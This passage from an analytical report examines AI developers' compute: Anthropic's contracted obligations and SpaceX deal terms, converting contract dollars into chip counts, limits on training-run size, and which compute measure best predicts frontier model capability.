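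| 26 October, Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| 26 October, Kahn | At least $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases alone, or with chip leases |
| 2 November, Rijo | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases |
| 10 November, EconoTimes | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

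Forlini's total includes $125–150 billion for Google's TPU chips from 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. Without that amount, Forlini's figure is $417 billion. The November totals exclude it too, but they include leases. Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases not yet started at 30 June, and around 30 September it began signing more under Anthropic Direct, worth $125.2 billion in rent. Adding both to the $417 billion gives about $864 billion, within 5% of the November total. The match is only rough, since some items may overlap and others may be missing. Adding the 2028–2031 TPU capacity to the November total would bring it to $1.03–1.05 trillion.

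Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but the figure probably includes later deals, because Anthropic signed its Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026. Downing's total of about $800 billion is close to the sum of Kahn's figure for cloud purchases and the $321.4 billion of leases.

An outsider cannot work out the total by adding up each supplier's contracts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Akamai, a cloud company, has disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai.

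The $70.7 billion matters far more for near-term capacity than the $900.9 billion. It is about 1.8 times Anthropic's annualized compute bill for the third quarter, so signed contracts alone imply substantial growth, and they probably understate it. If spending kept growing about fourfold a year, as it has recently, the bill for those 12 months would be roughly $100 billion, and Anthropic would need to sign contracts for about $30 billion more.

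Most of the near-term money is also fairly firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that in the 2 November version, $213.8 billion of the total depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or was open to termination, but only $4.3 billion of that was due by September 2027. The SpaceX contract seems to be excluded from these figures, because at full delivery SpaceX would charge more than $4.3 billion in two months. The amount that Anthropic or a supplier could cancel is therefore probably larger than $213.8 billion.

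### The SpaceX contract

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had run into delays in the connection and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers. The link to other data centres matters less for that work.

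SpaceX disclosed on 20 May that the price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the total, but also that either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX's final prospectus in June specified that neither could do so in the first three months. The binding commitment therefore covered about six months and at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described the deal as a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

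The two companies have since enlarged the deal and kept the exit clause. The ceiling had risen to $84.5 billion by late September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters. By late October it was $120.5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), which cites Anthropic's filing. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December.

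Anthropic and SpaceX now have two main agreements. Either side can give notice from January 2027 on one and from March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits are in April and at the end of May 2027. If both agreements ended on those dates, Anthropic would owe at most about $25 billion for the months after September 2026, a fifth of the $120.5 billion ceiling. Kahn's figure of $389.9 billion for Anthropic's four largest cloud suppliers still counts that ceiling in full.

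This exit clause matters more for Anthropic's capacity than for SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX told the SEC that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was so scarce. If that is still true in 2027, SpaceX could end the agreements without losing much revenue, but Anthropic would have to replace the compute when little was available.

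### Why dollars are a poor guide to chips

The SpaceX fee also shows how hard it is to work back from a contract's value to a number of chips. At the end of 2025 Colossus 1 had 276,000 H100e. If the original $1.25 billion a month had bought only those, the price would have been about $6.20 per H100e-hour (or $5.70 for a rounder 300,000). But the June prospectus described about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and Colossus 1 accounts for a little over 220,000 of them. If the other 105,000 or so were GB200s, at 2.53 H100e each, the total was about 540,000 H100e:

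$1.25 billion × 12 ÷ (540,000 × 8,760) ≈ $3.20 per H100e-hour

One detail about what the contract covers thus halves the estimated price, and even the lower figure is at least twice the $1.30 to $1.60 typical of cloud contracts in August 2025. Anthropic has not disclosed how many chips it will get for $3.1 billion a month. That would pay for about 1.3 million H100e at $3.20 per H100e-hour, or about 940,000 at the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX.

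The same problem affects the whole obligations table. The spending-to-chips formula divides spending by price and hours. By that formula, the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 would rent an average of 5 million H100e at $1.60 an hour or 1.8 million at $4.50. The money also covers infrastructure such as power and buildings, so both numbers should be lower.

The price per chip also changes from quarter to quarter. Anthropic's compute bill rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the company told investors that its short-term compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts, so its working capacity probably grew by less. Cape Fear Advisors notes that an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion that quarter, almost exactly what Anthropic spent on short-term compute.

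Contracts quoted in gigawatts are easier to convert into chips than those quoted in dollars, but when a contract gives both figures, they may not describe the same promise. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a note for investors, lists Amazon's contract as worth more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts. With Trainium2 chips, 5 gigawatts of IT power would be about 3.8 million H100e. If all of them ran for the full ten years, the $110 billion minimum would pay only about $0.33 per H100e-hour, a quarter of the lowest typical price in 2025, about $1.30. The minimum more likely pays for a fraction of the 5 gigawatts. At $1.30 it would rent just under a million H100e for ten years, or about 1.3 gigawatts. Amazon may well deliver more, but dividing the minimum payment by the maximum capacity does not give a meaningful price.

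### Plans, options and binding contracts

OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts of compute by 2030, up from about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Reaching that by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 74% a year, much slower than in 2024 and 2025, when its compute tripled each year. But OpenAI's suppliers would have to add an average of 5.6 gigawatts a year, nearly three times its total at the end of 2025. The 28 gigawatts added over the five years would equal seventy campuses the size of the Kentucky campus.

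If all 30 gigawatts were IT power running GB200s, they would power about 36 million H100e, well above the roughly 20 million that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise the count. If the target refers to the power drawn by whole sites, the IT power would be 18 to 27 gigawatts.

OpenAI can lower a target like this or move its date without owing anyone money. Some of the 28 gigawatts may rest on firm contracts and some on deals that OpenAI is still negotiating. The 300 megawatts it has discussed with SB Energy, for example, would supply about 1% of the 28 gigawatts. Comparing the 30 gigawatts with Anthropic's $900.9 billion would mean comparing a target with mostly signed obligations.

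Options and provisional arrangements fall between a plan and a contract. Amazon's "up to" 5 gigawatts is one example. Another is the $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Parekh's account of the draft appears to describe this capacity as still in negotiation, while Forlini describes it as capacity Anthropic had signed up for. It is absent from the obligations table, which suggests that Anthropic does not yet owe a fixed sum for it.

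A developer may not receive the compute it has contracted for. In its November amendment Anthropic added a warning that, if its suppliers lose access to finance, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". The technology analyst Nick Patience wrote on 19 November that one supplier, Lambda, had missed its deadline for a facility lease, which gave Anthropic the right to terminate a $34.9 billion contract, and that another, Nscale, had yet to find the financing on which up to $44.6 billion depends. Anthropic had not ended either contract by then. Together they are worth up to $79.5 billion, about 9% of everything Anthropic has signed for.

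Both companies are specialised AI clouds, which depend more on borrowing than Google or Amazon do and now have to pay high interest rates. CoreWeave, one of the largest, has unsecured bonds that yield around 15%. Nvidia, which has helped some of these clouds raise money, told investors in November that its commitments would apply only once a cloud company had its own financing in place and its capacity running. A new supplier will therefore have to raise the money for its first buildings and chips without Nvidia's backing.

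## How much compute can go into one training run

A developer cannot use all of its delivered chips in one training run. Marram, the invented developer, could use only 80,000 of its 320,000 working H100e to train its next big model, because the rest served customers, ran experiments or sat at distant sites. Real developers lose capacity in the same way, and some also have chips from several makers that are hard to combine.

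Some of these deductions are easier to reverse than others. A developer can pause its experiments for a few months, and it can take chips back from customers if it accepts the lost revenue, but it cannot move a data centre. The largest run it could do is therefore much bigger than its usual runs.

### Customers and experiments

Press reports and Anthropic's filing show roughly how two developers divide their compute spending between R&D and serving customers.

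| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference for customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | About 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Under a third | Over half |

Epoch AI took OpenAI's 2024 figures from reports on documents that investors saw that September, so the last quarter is a projection. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and booked $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If the period were three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion, or 77% of the total.

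For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI counts the $4.1 billion the company reportedly spent on training models as R&D compute, and calculates the inference cost from a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. The 2026 row comes from Downing's report of Anthropic's filing. The R&D half of OpenAI's fleet was about 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

Developers use R&D compute for much more than the final training run that produces a released model. They also test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of final runs at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. The share was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that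 disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

One might expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax does but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

These are shares of a year's spending, but a developer can concentrate much of its fleet on one run for a few months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 384,000 a year later. If it grew steadily, OpenAI had about 210,000 H100e in July 2024, so the run used between a fifth and a half of the fleet. Yet all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024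 cost only about $500 million in total.

A developer's largest training run can also shrink while its compute fleet grows. Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A bigger run would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks competition made OpenAI unwilling to wait.

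Experiments will probably go on taking a large share. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (R&D compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

where the labour can be human or AI. Doubling the labour alone raises progress by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. The exponents are assumptions, but the reasoning behind them is plain enough: researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. A developer whose AI agents write more code has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test it on.

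### From chips to operations

The total work done in a training run is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs, and it is well below 100% because chips often wait for data.

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second (989 trillion, to be more exact). With 100,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 35% utilisation:

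100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Outsiders rarely know the utilisation. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% when pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. At 15%, the same run would total only 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

Fleet estimates in H100e cannot go into this formula unchanged, because the unit is based on 8-bit speed. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so multiplying 100,000 H100e by the 8-bit speed would give 5.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for the run above. The earlier total for Marram, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP from 80,000 H100e, also uses the 8-bit speed and would fall to about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> if Marram trained in 16-bit. Some developers train in 8-bit, as MiniMax did with M2. For a mixed fleet, the safest method is to list the chips by type and use each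 type's speed in the format of the run, since not every chip is exactly half as fast in 16-bit.

The same formula also gives the number of chips a run needs. At 35% utilisation over 90 days, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which Anthropic says its frontier models have generally not exceeded, needs about 37,000 H100s. That is around 3% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, though the actual runs may have used more chips for less time.

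### Meta and Llama 3

Even one of the largest training runs can use a small share of a company's compute. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. The run used about twice as many operations as OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and was one of the largest known at the time. Those chips were 2% to 3% of the roughly 500,000 to 800,000 H100e that Meta had by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. The share was somewhat higher during training, earlier in the year, because Meta had fewer chips then.

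In 90 days at 35% utilisation, 16,000 H100s perform about 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The same calculation for Meta's whole fleet would give a run 30 to 50 times as large, but much of that fleet was not available to Meta's AI lab.

At the end of 2024, a ranking by owned chips would have put Meta far ahead of OpenAI, which owned almost none. OpenAI probably also had fewer chips in use (about 384,000 H100 equivalents against Meta's 560,000, though the ranges overlap). But it trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, at least two and a half times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

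Late in 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 GPUs, for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. The size of a cluster, even one built for training, is therefore only an upper estimate of the size of a run on it.

### Sites and chip types

Chips in a conventional training run have to exchange results constantly, so they need to be close together and similar in speed. For three developers, Epoch AI's estimates can be used to compare the whole accessible fleet with the largest known group of similar chips at one site.

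| Developer | Accessible compute (H100e) | Largest known group at one site (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI lab, end of 2024 | 248,000 | 100,000 | 40% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 | 470,000 | 39% |
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025 | 635,000 | 278,000 | 44% |

The shares are rough because the fleet estimates are rough. Anthropic's could be from 27% to 56%. OpenAI had the largest fleet at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI considers it less concentrated than Anthropic's. OpenAI's best-known campus, in Abilene, Texas, draws less power than the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore have been able to do a larger single-site training run than OpenAI, although a campus with newer chips can be faster on less power.

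Power is a common reason one site is not enough. At about 1,450 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 145 megawatts. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much, so developers have begun to train a model at several sites at once.

Developers usually spread a training run across chips by data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The groups then combine their changes so that all copies match before the next batch. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, a full exchange moves about 2 terabytes per copy, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a terabit per second. If each training step takes 20 seconds of computation and the chips wait for the exchange,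 they are idle almost half the time.

Newer methods let the copies train separately for a while before they synchronise, which can cut communication by a factor of as much as 500. In the same example, one exchange every 500 steps would waste less than 1% of the chips' time. Large cloud companies could also lease unused fibre-optic cable between their sites. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, though neither company has said how far apart the sites were. Epoch AI based its chip count for GPT-4.5 on one Microsoft cluster in Arizona, so the run may have used more than 100,000 H100s if other sites contributed many more chips.

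The technique has worked less well over ordinary internet connections. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips scattered across continents, but these models scored worse on benchmarks than conventionally trained models of similar size. The methods apply to whole copies of a model, and researchers had not established whether they work as well when developers have to split one copy between distant sites, which requires far more frequent exchanges. But for a developer with several large campuses and fast links between them, the biggest campus no longer sets a firm limit on the size of a run.

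Chip type remains a tighter constraint. In a synchronised run, faster chips must wait for slower ones, and engineers must write and tune the software separately for Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Anthropic's software for allocating jobs does not remove this constraint, because assigning each job to a suitable chip is much easier than spreading one pretraining run across all three types.

### Reinforcement learning

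These limits apply mainly to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take up much of the compute.

The chips that produce attempts do not need fast links to one another. Each can work alone, sending back results and collecting updated parameters from time to time. The results are tiny compared with the model's parameters. These chips can be at a distant site from the chips that do the updating, or be of a different make, so Kryś and colleagues consider this stage of training especially suitable for scattered compute. A developer could even use chips that serve customers at busier hours.

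In reinforcement learning, it is unclear which chips belong to the training run. Counting only the chips that update the parameters leaves out most of the computation, while counting every chip that has generated an attempt may include much of the developer's fleet. Synthetic data raises the same problem. If a developer spends a month generating text with an older model and then trains a new model on it, the total for the new model's final run leaves out the compute used that month.

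Operations are also a poorer measure of reinforcement learning than of pretraining, because reinforcement learning involves inference, which keeps fewer of a chip's arithmetic units busy. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, the 100,000 H100s of the worked example would perform only 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, a seventh of the pretraining total for the same chips and time. H100e is also a weak measure of reinforcement learning, as it is of inference.

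For OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, Epoch AI allowed for reinforcement learning and other additional training to have used 1% to 30% as much compute as the base model. Developers can also train several releases from the same base model. Denain and Wu count the base model's pretraining only once, so a later release can appear to have used very little compute even though it depends on a large earlier run.

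## Which compute figure best predicts frontier capability

A developer's total R&D compute should predict how capable its next models will be better than the size of its last training run does, because a model's own training total can leave out much of the compute used to develop it. The limited evidence points that way. Researchers have good data linking training compute to the scores of individual models, but almost none linking a developer's fleet to the quality of the models it releases a year later.

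### How far ahead each figure should work

A compute figure can only predict models that the chips have had time to produce. A large pretraining run takes three months or more, and reinforcement learning, testing and release add to that. Experiments take longer to improve a model, since researchers must find a better method before using it in a run. Contracted chips contribute nothing until the supplier delivers them. Nobody has measured the horizons below, which are rough inferences from these delays.

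| Figure | Horizon at which it should work best | Main way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run compute | The next release, three to nine months ahead | The developer finds a cheaper way to improve its models |
| R&D compute | Six to eighteen months | Developers differ in ideas, data and staff |
| Accessible compute | Six to eighteen months | Customers take up a larger share at one developer than at another |
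| Contracted compute | One to three years | Suppliers deliver late, or a party cancels |
| Owned compute | Two years or more | The owner rents its chips to a competitor |

### The five labs in 2026

By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most accessible compute, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI. Their order was different in 2026 on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which model's answers they prefer and a formula borrowed from chess converts the votes into ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Anthropic first in March with 1,503, ahead of SpaceXAI (under its earlier name, xAI) with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The report's top tier also includes Alibaba and DeepSeek but not Meta. If Meta counts as last of the five, the rank correlation between compute and Arena rating is −0.2, where 1 would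 mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines many benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. On 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, the highest result so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 both scored 61, although OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. In November, an Anthropic model again ranked first, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, although Anthropic was probably third in compute.

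OpenAI does better on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places scores from many benchmarks on one scale using the method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI lists eight new records between August 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI set six of them, Google DeepMind set one with Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic set the last with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI may have set so many partly because it releases models often. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points, and the uncertainty on each score is about 3 points either way.

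The order can also reverse on individual tests. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about professional documents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%, according to Artificial Analysis.

These comparisons cannot show whether accessible compute predicts capability. With five labs, only a near-perfect match between the compute and capability rankings would be statistically significant. The compute ranking is uncertain because most of the intervals overlap. The capability gaps are also small. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI on Arena means voters would prefer its model about 53% of the time.

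The developers' compute also changed during 2026, before they released the models in these rankings. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic roughly doubled its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and it spent nearly $10 billion in the third. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was therefore about 80% of OpenAI's planned quarterly average, compared with 42% of OpenAI's spending in 2025. Anthropic paid high prices for some of its new capacity, so its share of the chips probably rose less than its share of spending.

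Better models also bring in revenue that developers can spend on more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it signed several large compute deals soon afterwards. A comparison of compute and capability in late 2026 would probably show a strong correlation, but partly because revenue from Anthropic's models had funded its compute.

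### Evidence from individual models

The link between compute and capability is much clearer for individual models, whose compute varies far more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* analyzes the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. Models near the top of the compute range used about 1,300 times as much as those near the bottom, whereas the largest of the five labs' fleets was less than three times the size of the smallest.

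The paper's regression predicts each model's score from its training compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score about 69%. OpenAI has about 1.5 times as much accessible compute as Anthropic. If that lead carried over fully into training runs, it would be expected to raise a score of 50% to about 53%.

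Compute alone explains 32% of the variation among all the models and 45% among those from major developers. It explains far more at the frontier. In the paper's breakdown of the best model's score in each period, the share attributed to compute rises from 77% for an early Llama model to 88% for GPT-4.5.

Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* also finds that above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a mathematics test the gain is about 17 points, with much more scatter. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that developers have reached after post-training (the stage after pretraining) at each level of compute. This upper limit rises steadily with compute, but individual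 pretrained models often score below smaller ones. Compute therefore seems to predict the performance a developer could reach with a model more reliably than the performance the developer actually reaches.

These studies test training compute, so they provide little evidence on whether a developer's whole fleet of chips would predict capability better. The "Secret Sauce" paper calculates training compute as six operations per parameter per token of training data, which covers pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. Its data end in March 2025, just as developers were expanding their use of reinforcement learning.

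A better test could adapt the same regression to developers. For each developer and year, it would compare the ECI of the best model with the developer's compute six or twelve months earlier. The lag would reduce the effect of good models bringing in revenue that buys more chips. The test would also need to compare developers within the same year, because compute and capability both rise every year and would look related even if neither affected the other. Researchers could run the test once for each of the five compute figures and see which best predicts held-out results.

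The data needed to tell which compute figure best predicts frontier capability do not exist yet. Epoch AI's explorer covers five developers at three year-ends, so it offers at most 15 observations, and it has no separate series for R&D compute. It also leaves out the leading Chinese developers, and including them would greatly widen the range of compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

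The strongest evidence against single-run compute as a predictor of capability is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was better than GPT-4.5, released that February, at many useful tasks, including coding and search, although its final training run probably used less compute.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before they answer. After that, tripling the small amount of post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the large amount of pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance.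 In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments, each using more compute. OpenAI also had too little suitable training data and was in a hurry, so it improved a smaller model as far as it could. In 2025, R&D compute and capability both rose at OpenAI while single-run compute fell.

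tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024, a period too short for training methods to improve much. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, scored at or above that trend. Scaling still worked for GPT-4.5, but pretraining had become an expensive way to improve a model.

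Anthropic's models of the same period also did well with modest runs. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believed OpenAI had thought GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic said that Claude 3.6 Sonnet's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (reported in Willison 2025).

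Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that frontier models improved by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Yet the largest training run may not have grown for a year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that by early 2026 no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

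Single-run compute may become a better predictor again. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that post-training compute could at first grow tenfold every four months, but not for much more than a year, because post-training would soon make up a large part of the whole budget. Further gains of the same kind would then require larger runs, so Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

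### The case for R&D compute

R&D compute pays for final training runs and also for the experiments through which researchers find better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a model. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in terms of how long the task takes a person, that an AI agent completes half the time. The model starts from

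Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C the training compute, A the efficiency of the algorithms, and F an unspecified function. Algorithms improve through experiments, and improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experiments and training both take a constant share of R&D compute, then

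growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

where γ is the effect of training compute on the time horizon when the algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs and λ/β represents better algorithms. If λ/β were 1, to take an illustrative value, each would contribute half of the progress.

The model therefore predicts that if R&D compute grows half as fast, the time horizon will too. Whitfill and colleagues combined the model with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that case, AI agents that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

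The evidence for the model is limited. The model requires γ to be constant, and Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers varied compute but kept roughly the same methods. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within these families, or 95% after a correction for how the developers balanced parameters and data. The link to R&D compute rests on OpenAI's history alone. OpenAI's compute and time horizon both grew steadily from 2018 to 2025, but so did many other things at the company.

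The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve AI quickly on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli's model of software progress includes labour, and gives R&D compute an exponent of 0.45. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how countries could verify limits on AI development, uses

pace of capability = research productivity × (research compute)<sup>0.5</sup>

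so four times the research compute only doubles the pace.

The square-root relationship between compute and research pace helps explain why the five-lab rankings are so uninformative. OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025 and Anthropic about 60%. Applied to their year-end fleets, these shares imply about 870,000 H100e of R&D compute for OpenAI and 710,000 for Anthropic. Anthropic's R&D compute was about 80% of OpenAI's, so its research would have run at about 90% of OpenAI's pace. At 15 ECI points a year, a 10% difference in pace is 1.5 points after a year, half the margin of error on a single model's score. Small differences in skill or release dates could easily reverse the order.

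The spending gap is wider, since Anthropic spent only about half as much as OpenAI on R&D compute in 2025. But Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and it took the ECI record in June. This is consistent with R&D compute driving its rise.

AI agents may strengthen the connection between R&D compute and progress, since developers run them on their own chips. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. For illustration, 1,000 researchers each using $2,400 a day would use about $0.9 billion a year, under 2% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. Five more monthly doublings would raise that to $28 billion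 a year. Either the growth would have to slow, or OpenAI would have to divert chips from training and customers.

### The case for owned compute

Owning chips is much cheaper than renting them. If an H100e-hour costs Google less than $1 on its own chips and about $4.50 under its SpaceX contract, a company that owns its chips gets several times as much compute from the same research budget as one that rents at 2026 prices.

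The owner can also reassign chips to its own lab. Google DeepMind had about 46% of Google's working chips at the end of 2025. If Google had given DeepMind 90%, the lab would have had about 3.1 million H100e, nearly twice OpenAI's total. Meta's lab would have had about 1.4 million H100e with 80% of Meta's working chips.

Owned compute is better understood as a reserve that a parent company could give its lab than as a predictor of next year's models. So far, owners have more often rented chips out, and Google and SpaceX both supply Anthropic, which competes with their own labs. At the end of 2025 Google owned more AI chips than any other company, yet it held the ECI record only once between August 2025 and June 2026, for 23 days from 18 November to 11 December. Meta ranked second in owned compute among the five companies, but its lab is absent from Stanford's top tier.

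Contracted compute has a similar weakness. According to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI's spring 2026 memo estimating Anthropic's power capacity had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI wrote that it had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Anthropic signed its first SpaceX contract soon afterwards, and by May some outside forecasts gave each company 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. The gap in contracts had shrunk within weeks. The memo also focused mainly on having enough capacity to develop products and serve customers, which concerns revenue more than model quality.

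### Algorithms, data and staff

Compute leaves much of the difference in performance between models unexplained. In the "Secret Sauce" regression, the developer's identity accounts for 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on which models the sample includes. Another 32% to 47% is specific to individual models and unexplained by the data. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as a model at the 10th percentile with 41 times as much compute. Differences of this size can easily outweigh OpenAI's 1.5-fold compute advantage over Anthropic.

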